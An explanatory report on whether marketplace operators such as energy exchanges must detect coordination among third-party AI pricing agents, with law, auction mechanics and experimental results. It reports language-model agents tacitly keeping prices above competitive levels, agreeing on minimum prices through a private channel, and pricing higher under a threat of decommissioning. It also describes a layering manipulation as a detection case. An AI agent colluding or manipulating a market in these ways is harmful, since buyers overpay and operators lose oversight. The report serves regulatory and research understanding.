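# Marketplace operators' duties to detect coordination among third-party AI agents

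## Who runs the market, who trades in it and what AI agents do there

A marketplace operator is a company or public body that runs a market for others. It admits participants, writes the rules, receives orders and usually works out the price. Power exchanges, procurement platforms, ad exchanges and ride-hailing services all have operators. Many of the firms that trade there now use software, rather than a person, to decide each bid or price. This software is a third-party agent if it is not the operator's own, and the person or firm it acts for is its principal.

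Such agents can end up acting together against the other side of the market. Sellers' agents may keep prices up, or buyers' agents may keep them down, sometimes without instructions from their principals or messages to one another. Coordination here means that several participants behave in ways that depend on one another and move the outcome in their joint favour, whether or not the law forbids it. Buyers who overpay as a result can rarely tell, because they see the price but not the bids behind it, which the operator has.

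### The four markets

On a power exchange, the sellers are mainly electricity producers and the buyers mainly suppliers, which resell the power to homes and businesses. Large factories, grid operators, banks and trading companies also take part, but households do not, according to EPEX SPOT's *Fundamentals of European Electricity Markets*. Most power is traded in a day-ahead auction, where members submit orders for each quarter-hour of the next day and a matching algorithm calculates the price. Members then correct their positions in the intraday market. EPEX SPOT's *Annual Trading Results of 2025* (2026) report 455 members, 917.5 terawatt-hours traded in the year and an average of more than a million intraday trades a day. Exchanges charge by the quantity traded. Nord Pool, a competitor, charges €21,500 a year for access to its Nordic and Baltic markets plus €0.055 per megawatt-hour in the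 day-ahead auction, according to its *Fee Schedule* for 2026. A member that trades 1,000 megawatt-hours in the auction therefore pays €55 on top of the annual fee, regardless of the power's price. Trading is anonymous, but the exchange knows who sent every order, including those that found no match. It also knows when each order was sent, because EPEX SPOT ranks competing orders by price and then by time stamp. The exchange knows which accounts belong together as well, because Nord Pool bills a single representative for all the clients it trades for.

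A procurement platform has one buyer, often a ministry, a city or a hospital, and several suppliers who compete to sell to it. The buyer publishes what it needs, and the suppliers submit sealed offers by a deadline. The winner is the cheapest offer or the one that scores best on price and quality together. Some platforms instead run live reverse auctions, in which suppliers undercut one another until time runs out. In both cases the suppliers' offers set the price, below any ceiling the buyer has fixed. A government may pay for its platform out of the budget, while private platforms charge subscriptions or a fee on the contract. Outsiders usually learn who won and for how much. The operator also has the losing offers, the time each arrived, and log-in records that may link two supposed rivals to the same office.

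An ad exchange auctions the space on a web page or in an app at the moment a user opens it. Publishers sell the space and advertisers buy it, usually through an agency and a buying platform that bids for them. The best-known exchange is Google's AdX, which Search Engine Land's *Google avoids AdX breakup in ad tech antitrust case* describes as a marketplace of real-time auctions. The bids set the price, above any floor the publisher has chosen, and the exchange keeps a percentage. Its auction rules can shift a great deal of money. A US court found that Google had used dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors and tilt auctions towards its own business, but in September 2026 the judge declined to make Google sell the exchange and ordered it to change its conduct instead (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The exchange has a record of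 every bid, including when it arrived and which account placed it, while a losing bidder learns little about the bids that beat it.

In ride-hailing, passengers buy and drivers sell, but unlike in the other markets, neither side sets the price on the largest services. The operator's software quotes the fare, offers the trip to a driver, and raises fares in districts where cars are scarce. The operator keeps a share of what the passenger pays. Drivers control supply by choosing whether to be online, where to wait, and which trips to refuse. Only the operator can see all of this activity together, because it has data on every driver's position, log-offs and refusals, the links between cars and fleet owners, and the fares that passengers looked at and did not take.

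### Whose bid sets the price

The other three markets use auctions, and the common formats differ in whose bid fixes the price.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Suppose a car maker values an ad slot at €5 and a bank values it at €4. The car maker gains nothing by bidding €5, because it would pay all that the slot is worth to it. It bids lower, say €4.20, and gains €0.80 if that still beats the bank's bid. Sealed tenders work the same way, except that the lowest offer wins. If suppliers offer €90,000, €100,000 and €110,000, the buyer pays €90,000. In both formats, a bidder can profit from knowing a rival's bid in advance.

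In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. The car maker can bid the full €5 that the slot is worth to it and pay €4. Bidding €4.50 would save nothing, and bidding €3.50 would lose a slot it could have had for €4. It is therefore safe to bid the slot's full value, but the price depends on a losing bidder. If the bank doesn't bid, the car maker pays €2. Google's exchange used this format until 2019, when it switched to first-price auctions.

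Power exchanges use a uniform price in the day-ahead auction. The operator ranks offers from lowest to highest price and accepts them until they cover demand. The last plant needed sets the price that all suppliers receive and all buyers pay, as Vattenfall's *What is EPEX SPOT?* explains. Suppose a wind farm offers 50 megawatt-hours at €10, a hydro plant 30 at €40 and a gas plant 40 at €90, and demand is 75. Wind and hydro cover demand, so everyone trades at €40 and buyers pay €3,000 in total. If the wind farm offers 10 megawatt-hours less, wind and hydro supply only 70, so the gas plant must run and the price for everyone rises to €90. Buyers then pay €6,750, and the wind farm receives €3,600 instead of €2,000 despite selling less. Most intraday trading is continuous, with a separate price for each deal.

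### Fixed rules, learning pricers and language-model agents

The term "AI agent" covers both simple and sophisticated software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) require an agent to work in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome. They acknowledge that chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too, but their subject is agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. European energy law instead looks at what the program decides. Under REMIT, the EU regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets, trading is algorithmic when a program determines something about an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. ACER, the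 EU agency for cooperation among energy regulators, explains in its *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) that a program that only routes orders to an exchange does not count.

The simplest agent follows a fixed pricing rule. A battery owner might set the agent to buy electricity below €30 a megawatt-hour, sell above €90, and undercut the cheapest rival by ten cents. A person chooses every number, and anyone who reads the rule can predict what the agent will do.

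A reinforcement-learning pricer has a goal, usually profit, and arrives at its rule by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common version, the software keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from taking action *a* (charging a certain price) in situation *s* (for instance, the prices rivals charged last time). After each action it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

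Here r is the profit just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate in the new situation s′. The number α sets how fast the estimates change, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later profit gets. Suppose the estimate for charging €50 is 1,000, the round brings a profit of 130, the best estimate in the new situation is also 1,000, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The bracket comes to 130 + 900 − 1,000 = 30, and the estimate rises to 1,003. Over many thousands of rounds, the software increasingly chooses the prices with the highest estimates. Because later profit counts, even without a programmed rule it may learn to avoid a price cut that would raise profit now but provoke rivals to retaliate later.

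A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language. The battery's owner might ask it to sell the stored power for as much as possible within the exchange's rules, and leave it to read the rule book, follow the weather forecast and place the orders. The owner has less to specify, so the agent has more to decide. Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what the principal meant and how the agent interprets the instruction while it runs. The agent's plan may leave out a standard of conduct that the owner thought too obvious to mention.

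### What is in use in 2026

Older kinds of software still do most of the trading, although language-model agents get most of the attention. The best figures are for energy markets. ACER, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that automated systems accounted for 44 percent of the volume on EPEX in 2020 and 70 percent in 2024. S&P Global's *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023) reports that 83 percent of orders on EPEX SPOT came in through direct software connections. That share can include orders that a person decided on, so it isn't directly comparable with ACER's figures.

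It is much less clear who runs these algorithms. The law requires participants to declare algorithmic trading, but only 671 of the 21,169 on ACER's register had done so. ACER contrasts this figure with what its surveillance analysts observe. Some of the others surely don't use algorithms, so we don't know how many failed to declare. From 29 October 2027, ACER will start to receive a code that identifies the algorithm behind a transaction, which should help show who runs these algorithms.

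In 2024, the Dutch competition and energy regulator, ACM, reported that most of the algorithms were rule-based, with traders setting the parameters, and that self-learning ones were slowly appearing (*Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*). ACM relied on interviews and a survey and did not examine the systems. There is a sizeable research literature on reinforcement learning in this field. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) traces it from Q-learning for storage to deep-learning methods with strong reported results for batteries on EPEX SPOT. These results do not show that anyone uses the methods to trade. Autonomous bidding itself is in commercial use, however. Reid and colleagues cite Tesla's Autobidder, which bids for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

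In advertising, automated bidding is routine. EMARKETER's *FAQ on AI media buying* dates Google's Performance Max to November 2021 and Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns to 2022. Both set bids and divide budgets automatically. Google and Meta also sell the ad space, so these are operators' own agents. Koa, from the independent buying platform The Trade Desk, is closer to a third-party agent. Language-model agents are very new. PubMatic, which sells ad space for publishers, introduced a system for them in January 2026 and reported live campaigns with a few agencies, according to PPC Land's *Ten hard truths separating AI advertising hype from working systems*. Other projects had not yet launched. EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge* describes one of them, a video-buying agent from the agency group WPP Media, as in development. EMARKETER's *Agentic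 Media Buying* puts widespread adoption years away.

In procurement, the documented case is a buyer, Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate one-to-one with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets. The suppliers are still people, and Reid and colleagues treat agents on both sides as a near-term extension. In live reverse auctions, suppliers have long had fixed-rule tools that undercut the lowest offer down to a floor. Language-model agents that bid against each other for public contracts seem to be more a prospect than a current practice. In ride-hailing, the operator has the sophisticated software. Some drivers use apps that accept or refuse trips by preset thresholds, but there is little public evidence that fleet owners hand such decisions to learning software.

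The picture is similar outside these four markets. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces and insurers, and found mostly internal assistants and tightly restricted customer-service agents. It was not yet clear to them how highly autonomous agents would be useful in dealings with outsiders. Regulators still expect growth. In October, four British regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), to prepare for wider use of personal agents. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, said in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that agents that automate purchases were not yet on the market in France. It also put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the world market for AI agents at more than 84 percent, so rival principals who do adopt such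 agents will often get them from the same company.

### Why one participant cannot govern the whole

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as when an insurer runs a chain of agents to process claims. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and nobody governs the whole system.

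Marketplaces belong in the federated tier. A single operator sets the terms and mediates between participants who want different things. A marketplace's governance has two layers: an agreement, such as a membership contract, and an infrastructure of order formats, identity checks and monitoring.

A wind-farm owner can log its own agent's decisions on a power exchange, cap its prices and switch it off. It cannot inspect a rival's agent, and in an anonymous market it does not know which rival its agent is reacting to. Its own logs may show only an agent responding sensibly to prices. Any coordination lies in the relation between several firms' orders, and no participant has the other firms' records. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. They add that collusion typically benefits the organisation that deployed the agent and harms consumers and the integrity of the market.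 An owner who noticed collusion would therefore have little reason to complain.

The framework is for language-model agents, and Reid and colleagues do not claim that it extends to narrower software. On this point it seems to apply even to a ten-line pricing rule, because the difficulty comes from who holds which records, which does not depend on the type of software.

Each operator sees only the conduct that passes through its own system. EPEX SPOT and Nord Pool both offer trading in Germany, France and the Netherlands, and power companies also trade with each other outside any exchange. Similarly, a driver may have two ride-hailing apps open at once. Within its own system, however, an operator can compare every participant's orders, which no participant can do. This raises the questions of what the operator must watch for, what it must report and to whom, and what it must prevent through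 its rules.

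## What counts as coordination

Suppose two battery owners each offer power on an exchange at €90 a megawatt-hour, although both could profitably sell at €70. The operator sees two identical offers. The owners may have agreed on the price, or their agents may have learned that if one cuts its price, the other will too. The owners may also have let the same software company set their prices, or they may use separate agents that run on the same language model and arrived at the same price. Asking what the second agent would have done if the first had offered €70 helps to separate these cases.

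### Four routes to the same price

In an explicit agreement, participants promise each other something, such as a minimum price. If two owners agree to charge more than €70, for example, one who offers €70 breaks the promise and gives the other a grievance. The promise can also concern quantity, as when drivers arrange in a chat group to log off together. The US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All three require an agreement between independent actors, as the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in a 2026 essay. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Both laws cover price fixing between competitors.

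The law is less clear when two agents make a deal without their principals' knowledge. Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. On that reading, US law might not reach the principals. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are stricter. They compare a pricing algorithm to an employee who works under the firm's control and whose conduct the firm is liable for.

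In tacit coordination nobody promises anything. Each agent keeps its price up because a cut would provoke a response. If the first agent had offered €70, the second would soon have followed, and the first would have lost most of what it gained. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out when this holds for two sellers. Let C be a seller's profit per round while both keep the price high, D its profit in a round when it undercuts, and N its profit once both compete. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round's profit. If a single cut ends the high price for good, the seller will leave its price alone only if

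δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With C at €100, D at €130 and N at €70, the threshold is 30/60, or 0.5. A less patient seller will undercut. If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the denominator becomes D − C + ρ(C − N) and the threshold rises. If it notices one cut in four, the threshold is 30/37.5, or 0.8. An operator that shows every participant its rivals' prices therefore makes tacit coordination easier to sustain.

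US law generally doesn't prohibit such conduct because there is no agreement. EU law has a second category, the concerted practice. In a 1972 case about dyestuffs, the European Court of Justice defined it as coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. For example, one firm might disclose its planned price to another without asking for anything in return, and the other might take it into account. The firms must still have some direct or indirect contact, and the court accepts that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Two agents that merely watch each other's prices therefore seem to comply with both US and EU law.

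A third possibility is delegation to a common bidder or a shared pricing tool, as when one agency bids for rival advertisers. The second battery's offer would have changed along with the first, because one company chose both. US lawyers call an arrangement a hub-and-spoke cartel if each competitor agrees with a central company, even if the competitors never talk to each other. According to Hovenkamp, a company that collects data from sellers and returns it in aggregated form runs an information exchange, which is often lawful, but if the sellers also commit to charging the price it recommends, they are fixing prices.

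US courts have not applied this line consistently. In the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, a court described landlords who supplied private data and agreed to set rents based on the pooled information. The Justice Department later obtained a consent decree against the company. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used similar software. The hotels usually followed its recommendations but did not have to. Hovenkamp thinks that decision was wrong. California has since prohibited anyone from distributing a common pricing algorithm if they coerce others to adopt its prices.

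The European Court of Justice decided two cases involving intermediaries in 2016. In *Eturas*, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. In *VM Remonts*, one service provider had prepared bids for three rivals in a Latvian food tender. One ground for holding a bidder liable for such a provider's anticompetitive acts is that the bidder could reasonably have foreseen them and accepted the risk. *VM Remonts* is perhaps the closest precedent for a firm that hires a bidding agent without asking who else uses it.

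The last possibility is correlated behaviour. Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice in the same situation. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their branch of a software project the same name. Strictly speaking, this isn't coordination, because neither agent's conduct depends on the other's. If someone had told the first battery's agent to offer €70, the second would still have offered €90, at least until it saw the new price. Correlated behaviour need not benefit the agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time and ruined their scores. Neither US nor EU law prohibits correlated behaviour without some agreement or contact. It matters here because the buyer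 may pay the same €90 as it would under coordination, and the operator sees the same two offers. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office has warned in Fortune of similar herding among trading agents if a few companies supply most of them.

### What pricing agents do in experiments

The standard laboratory market for pricing software dates from 2020, when Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had Q-learning agents compete on price for hundreds of thousands of rounds. They measured a profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 percent if they earn as much as a monopolist. Schildknecht reprogrammed the experiment in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) and confirmed gains of 70 to 90 percent. The agents punished a price cut with a price war and then returned to the high price. The practical relevance was doubtful, however, because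 few firms would let software set bad prices for that long while it learned.

Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market. The agents sold similar products that each cost $1 to make. Competition would lead to a price of $1.47, while a monopolist owning both sellers would charge $1.92. In each of a run's 300 rounds, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes to itself. It did not know the demand formula or that its rival was software, and it could not send messages. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

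Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions in 21 runs each. One version told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level in both. Over the last 50 rounds, they averaged $1.69 under the second version and were higher under the first, where total profits were close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily write either version in good faith. When Fish and colleagues reran the first version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, the average price was $1.79.

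Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason the agents set high prices. Of 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the simulation to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the next price by about 4 cents on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Avoiding price wars therefore contributes to the high prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

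How much the agents reacted to each other is less clear. When the rival's last price was $1 higher, an agent's own price was about 10 cents higher under the first version of the instructions and only about 2 cents higher under the second. The second result is barely distinguishable from zero, yet prices under that version were still well above $1.47. The high prices may therefore come partly from two copies of one model making the same choice, which would be correlated behaviour rather than tacit coordination, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

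Auctions gave similar results. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly in a first-price auction for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value. Agents whose instructions stressed that lower bids bring higher profits often bid far less and earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents whose instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

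The choice of model also matters. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the profit-focused instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mention lower prices, the average price fell below the competitive level.

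Most of these experiments paired identical agents, whereas real participants differ. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the same market. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A patient agent had instructions to value future profit (δ = 0.95), and a short-sighted one had instructions to ignore it (δ = 0). Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price. The other combinations charged more:

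| Sellers, in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues | Price above $1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning pricer that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
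| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data cut the effect by more than half, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Mixing strong and weak agents in a market is therefore not a safeguard against coordination.

Keppo and colleagues conclude from the table's last rows that a fifth seller breaks up collusion, which seems too optimistic. The table compares every market with the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers join. With the same demand formula and parameters, it would be about $1.31 for five sellers. The five sellers' prices never settled, but even the lowest price in the final round averaged $1.51, about 15 percent higher.

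Agents that tend to coordinate can reach an agreement when they are able to message each other. Anthropic placed three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

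*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports a less clear-cut result in a market closer to a power exchange. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Sellers valued a lot at $80 and buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90. When sellers could message one another, they asked for more, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But their total profit was lower, at $451 compared with $613, with wide margins of error. Five sellers who each sold a lot every round at $90 would have earned $1,500 in total, so many possible trades evidently never happened. Buyers could refuse to trade, and the attempt to coordinate brought the sellers no clear gain.

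Pressure from the principal had a larger effect. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Without that threat, a warning that an overseer was reading the messages lowered the average price to $86.24. With both, it was $96.16. An operator should therefore not expect much from announcing alone that it monitors the market.

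### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from a market with simpler software: German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017. No public list showed which stations used them, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations might also adopt software because their local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison of margins. To reduce this distortion, the study relied on adoption by a brand's headquarters, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

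Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Softer competition explains this better than improved demand forecasts, which should also help a station with no rival. The published abstract gives no percentages, but an early working paper by Assad and the same colleagues reported an increase of 9 percent for stations with competitors, and 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted. The estimates changed between drafts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

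The study doesn't establish which form of coordination occurred. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing*, noted that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. The stations' algorithms may have learned to react to each other, or the developer may have designed its product to soften competition among its customers. Harrington also observed that nobody had yet documented learning algorithms reaching supracompetitive prices on their own in a real market. Two years later, Keppo and colleagues still considered language-model pricing too recent for public field data on a useful scale.

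### Are the laboratory markets too simple?

Many economists hesitate, with good reason, to draw conclusions from these experiments. In real markets, demand fluctuates, costs differ, competitors come and go, and participants see only part of what others do. The experimental setup may also steer agents towards coordination. An agent given 100 rounds of history against a single rival and told to maximise long-run profit faces a textbook problem in repeated games, and its model was probably trained on texts that discuss such problems.

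*Position* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML that calls for mandatory certification of such agents, argues that this objection would rule out any simulation. That is true of the objection's most sweeping version, but an operator can accept simulations in general and still doubt that it can learn much about a market with 455 members from one with two sellers. *Position* also argues that nobody can measure supracompetitive profits in real markets because demand is unknown. The petrol study weakens this reply, since Assad and colleagues could compare margins without knowing the full demand curve.

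Real markets also have features that make coordination easier, such as repeated encounters between the same competitors and predictable seasonal demand. A daily power auction has both. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added some realism by making demand slightly random or giving one seller a better product. *Position* reports that tacit collusion persisted even when the agents were instructed not to collude.

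Still, Keppo and colleagues' results on patience and data suggest that ordinary differences between firms reduce the effect considerably. The experiments are good evidence that language-model agents can arrive at high prices without being instructed to, but they give an operator little basis for estimating how often this happens in its own market. The operator would learn more from a simulation with its own auction rules, typical participants and realistic information.

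### Three hard cases

Suppose two electricity sellers use agents that always match the lowest price. Each sells 50 megawatt-hours at €90 and has costs of €50 per megawatt-hour, for a profit of €2,000. If one could cut its price to €80 and win all 100 megawatt-hours, it would earn €3,000. But if the other matches the cut at once, the first still sells only 50 and earns €1,500. Neither has a reason to cut, so the price stays at €90. This is tacit coordination, even though both agents follow a one-line rule. If a third seller with lower costs offers €60, however, the same rule brings both sellers' prices down, and buyers benefit.

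Matching prices alone are not enough to identify coordination. When Anthropic removed all direct channels between its agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were, and sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition. An operator needs to know how far prices are above cost and what happens after a seller cuts its price. Without any agreement or contact, matching is lawful in the US and the EU even when it keeps prices high. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article, argues that one firm with a superior algorithm can cause prices to rise without collusion, and that antitrust law cannot solve this problem.

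The second case is two firms that buy the same repricing tool. Harrington points out that a tool that responds better to changes in demand can raise a firm's profit even if no rival uses it, so the purchase alone is weak evidence of a plan to coordinate. He proposes looking at prices instead. In his model, if firms adopt the tool independently, their average price does not depend on how many others have adopted it. If they have agreed to adopt it, the developer in effect manages a cartel, and the average price rises with the share of firms that use the tool. The petrol stations' margins resemble the second pattern, since they rose only once every local station had adopted. But separate algorithms that react to each other could produce the same pattern, so the test does not replace evidence of the agreement itself.

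To apply the test, an operator must find out who uses which tool, because orders alone do not show this. It should also ask whether the tool uses one client's confidential data to set another's price, and whether clients have committed to following its recommendations. If neither is true, the clients are in effect using two separate agents with the same software. Any coordination between the agents would then be tacit, and their prices might be correlated without any coordination.

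Finally, many agents may react to the same public signal. Suppose a nuclear plant's operator announces an outage and twenty agents raise their offers within a minute. Power has become scarcer, so each seller would gain from a higher price even if the others left theirs unchanged. The increases are correlated but not coordinated. The case would be different if a large seller announced that prices "need to recover" and the other agents raised their offers the next morning, although neither costs nor demand had changed. A seller that raised its price alone would then lose business, so the increase is profitable only if the others follow.

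A public signal can serve as a cue for tacit coordination, and its legal treatment depends on who sent it and why. Harrington notes that US courts have been reluctant to infer an agreement from public announcements alone, even egregious ones. In the EU, an announcement that is useful mainly to competitors can count as indirect contact and so support a finding of a concerted practice. The operator can at least check whether a signal contained information about costs or demand, and whether agents that ignored it gained or lost by doing so.

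## The duty to watch and report on European energy exchanges

Of the four kinds of operator, EU energy exchanges have the clearest legal duty to look for misconduct by the firms that trade on them. REMIT has prohibited insider trading and manipulation in wholesale electricity and gas markets since 2011, and its Article 15 requires exchanges to watch for breaches and report them. US federal rules give this task to separate monitoring units. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) extended Article 15 and added rules on algorithmic trading. Neither Article 15 nor the algorithmic trading rules mention coordination between agents, so an exchange must report it only if it could be manipulation or another breach of REMIT.

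### Who must watch, and for what

Article 15 applies to anyone who professionally arranges trades in wholesale energy. ACER's *Market surveillance by persons professionally arranging or executing transactions* (2026) includes exchanges, brokers, platforms for network capacity, and grid operators that run balancing markets in this group. The revision expressly added firms that let others trade through their exchange account (direct electronic access). All of these are "intermediaries" below. Since November 2024, some firms that execute trades for themselves or for clients have had similar duties.

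Under ACER's broad test for arranging, anyone who assists others as part of their regular paid work, in a way that directly or indirectly brings about a trade, is arranging it. A literal reading could include a company that hosts bidding agents for several power producers. REMIT does not name such companies, so their position is uncertain.

An intermediary must have effective arrangements, systems and procedures for finding breaches, and must ensure that its surveillance staff are independent and protected from conflicts of interest. These breaches are insider trading (Article 3), failure to publish inside information such as a plant outage (Article 4) and market manipulation (Article 5). Before 2024, intermediaries had to report only suspicious trades. They must now also report suspicious orders, including those that a trader changed or cancelled. This is important for algorithms, which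 can send and withdraw many orders for every trade they make.

An intermediary must report when it reasonably suspects that an order or trade could breach the rules. It does not need proof, because the national regulator decides whether a breach took place, but an unusual pattern alone is not enough. ACER expects a person to check whatever the software finds and add context, since unexamined alerts, many of them false alarms, are of little use to a regulator. If the intermediary lacks the data to analyse a case fully, ACER wants it to report anyway and explain what is missing.

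The intermediary must report without further delay, and at most four weeks after the day it became aware of the suspicious event. Because the deadline runs from awareness, an exchange that didn't look for suspicious events would never miss it. The separate duty to have effective systems closes this gap. About 8 percent of the intermediaries in ACER's survey had no system, which ACER considers a breach in itself.

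### From a flag to the regulator

Suppose an agent has 10 megawatt-hours to sell from a battery on an intraday market where the best buyer offers €80 per megawatt-hour. It places five large buy orders at €81 to €85. Demand now looks strong, and another buyer offers €86. The agent sells to that buyer, earning an extra €60, and cancels its five orders. Traders call this layering. Ihasz and Toth (2021), in slides for an ACER webinar, define it by both the pattern of orders and trades and the fact that the orders on one side are not genuine.

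The exchange's surveillance software runs screens, which are statistical tests that pick out orders for closer inquiry. A screen for layering might look for large orders on one side of the order book, a trade on the other side and quick cancellation of the large orders. When the software finds this combination, it flags the orders and a surveillance analyst opens a case.

The analyst checks whether the pattern has occurred before and whether news, such as a revised wind forecast, could explain the cancellations. A profile of the member's normal trading would help, but only 7 percent of the intermediaries that ACER surveyed regularly update their client data and use them as a benchmark for suspicious behaviour. The analyst may also ask the member for an explanation. Of the intermediaries surveyed, 65 percent did this in a traceable way, and the rest did not contact the member.

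The member's answer depends on what it knows about its own agent. Nord Pool's *REMIT best practice report* has sections on testing, approving, monitoring and keeping records of trading algorithms, and a separate section on algorithms from outside vendors. A member that follows these practices can show which version was running and what limits it had. If the agent runs on a language model, the member may still be unable to tell from those records why the agent placed five orders and withdrew them. Saying the orders were a mistake doesn't necessarily end the case, because ACER describes erroneous orders as a form of market manipulation. Nord Pool's report also discusses this point.

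If the suspicion remains, the analyst writes a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) and submits it through ACER's online platform. According to ACER's *Persons professionally arranging or executing transactions market surveillance* (2025), the report must reach ACER and the regulators of both the country where the trader is registered and the country where the energy is delivered. If the agent did the same thing on twelve days, a good STOR analyses all twelve together.

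Intermediaries told ACER that they took an average of 2.2 weeks to detect a suspicious event and another 2.4 weeks to report it. On these figures, an exchange would report layering about a month after it happened. ACER doubts the figures because many intermediaries that gave a reporting time had not sent it any reports.

The national regulator then decides whether to investigate and whether to impose a fine. ACER can investigate cross-border cases itself, but it cannot fine anyone for manipulation. It planned to start these investigations in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ACER unveils how it will conduct cross-border investigations* (2026). At the end of March 2026, ACER had 453 potential breaches under review. Fines across the EU totalled just over €1.2 million in the preceding twelve months.

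A Spanish case shows what this system can catch. In 2024 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, sanctioned three companies whose bots had sent the exchange OMIE large numbers of orders, most of them allegedly not genuine and too incomplete to be valid. The decisions were open to appeal. According to ACER, the companies aimed to slow down OMIE's system so that their real sell orders would be first in the queue when extra capacity to France became available. OMIE had noticed disruptive bots earlier and had introduced controls on them in April 2022. Although the three companies used the same tactic, OMIE did not need to compare their orders, because each company's were suspicious on their own. Two agents that keep each other's prices up may each send only a few ordinary orders, so a screen that examines one firm at a time would miss them.

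### What traders must declare about their algorithms

Article 5a puts duties on the traders themselves. A firm that uses algorithmic trading must test and monitor its systems, set limits on them and prevent them from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. It must also have controls to ensure that the systems comply with REMIT and with the rules of each exchange they connect to. If an exchange's rulebook prohibited a certain kind of coordination, members that use algorithmic trading would therefore be legally required to have controls against it.

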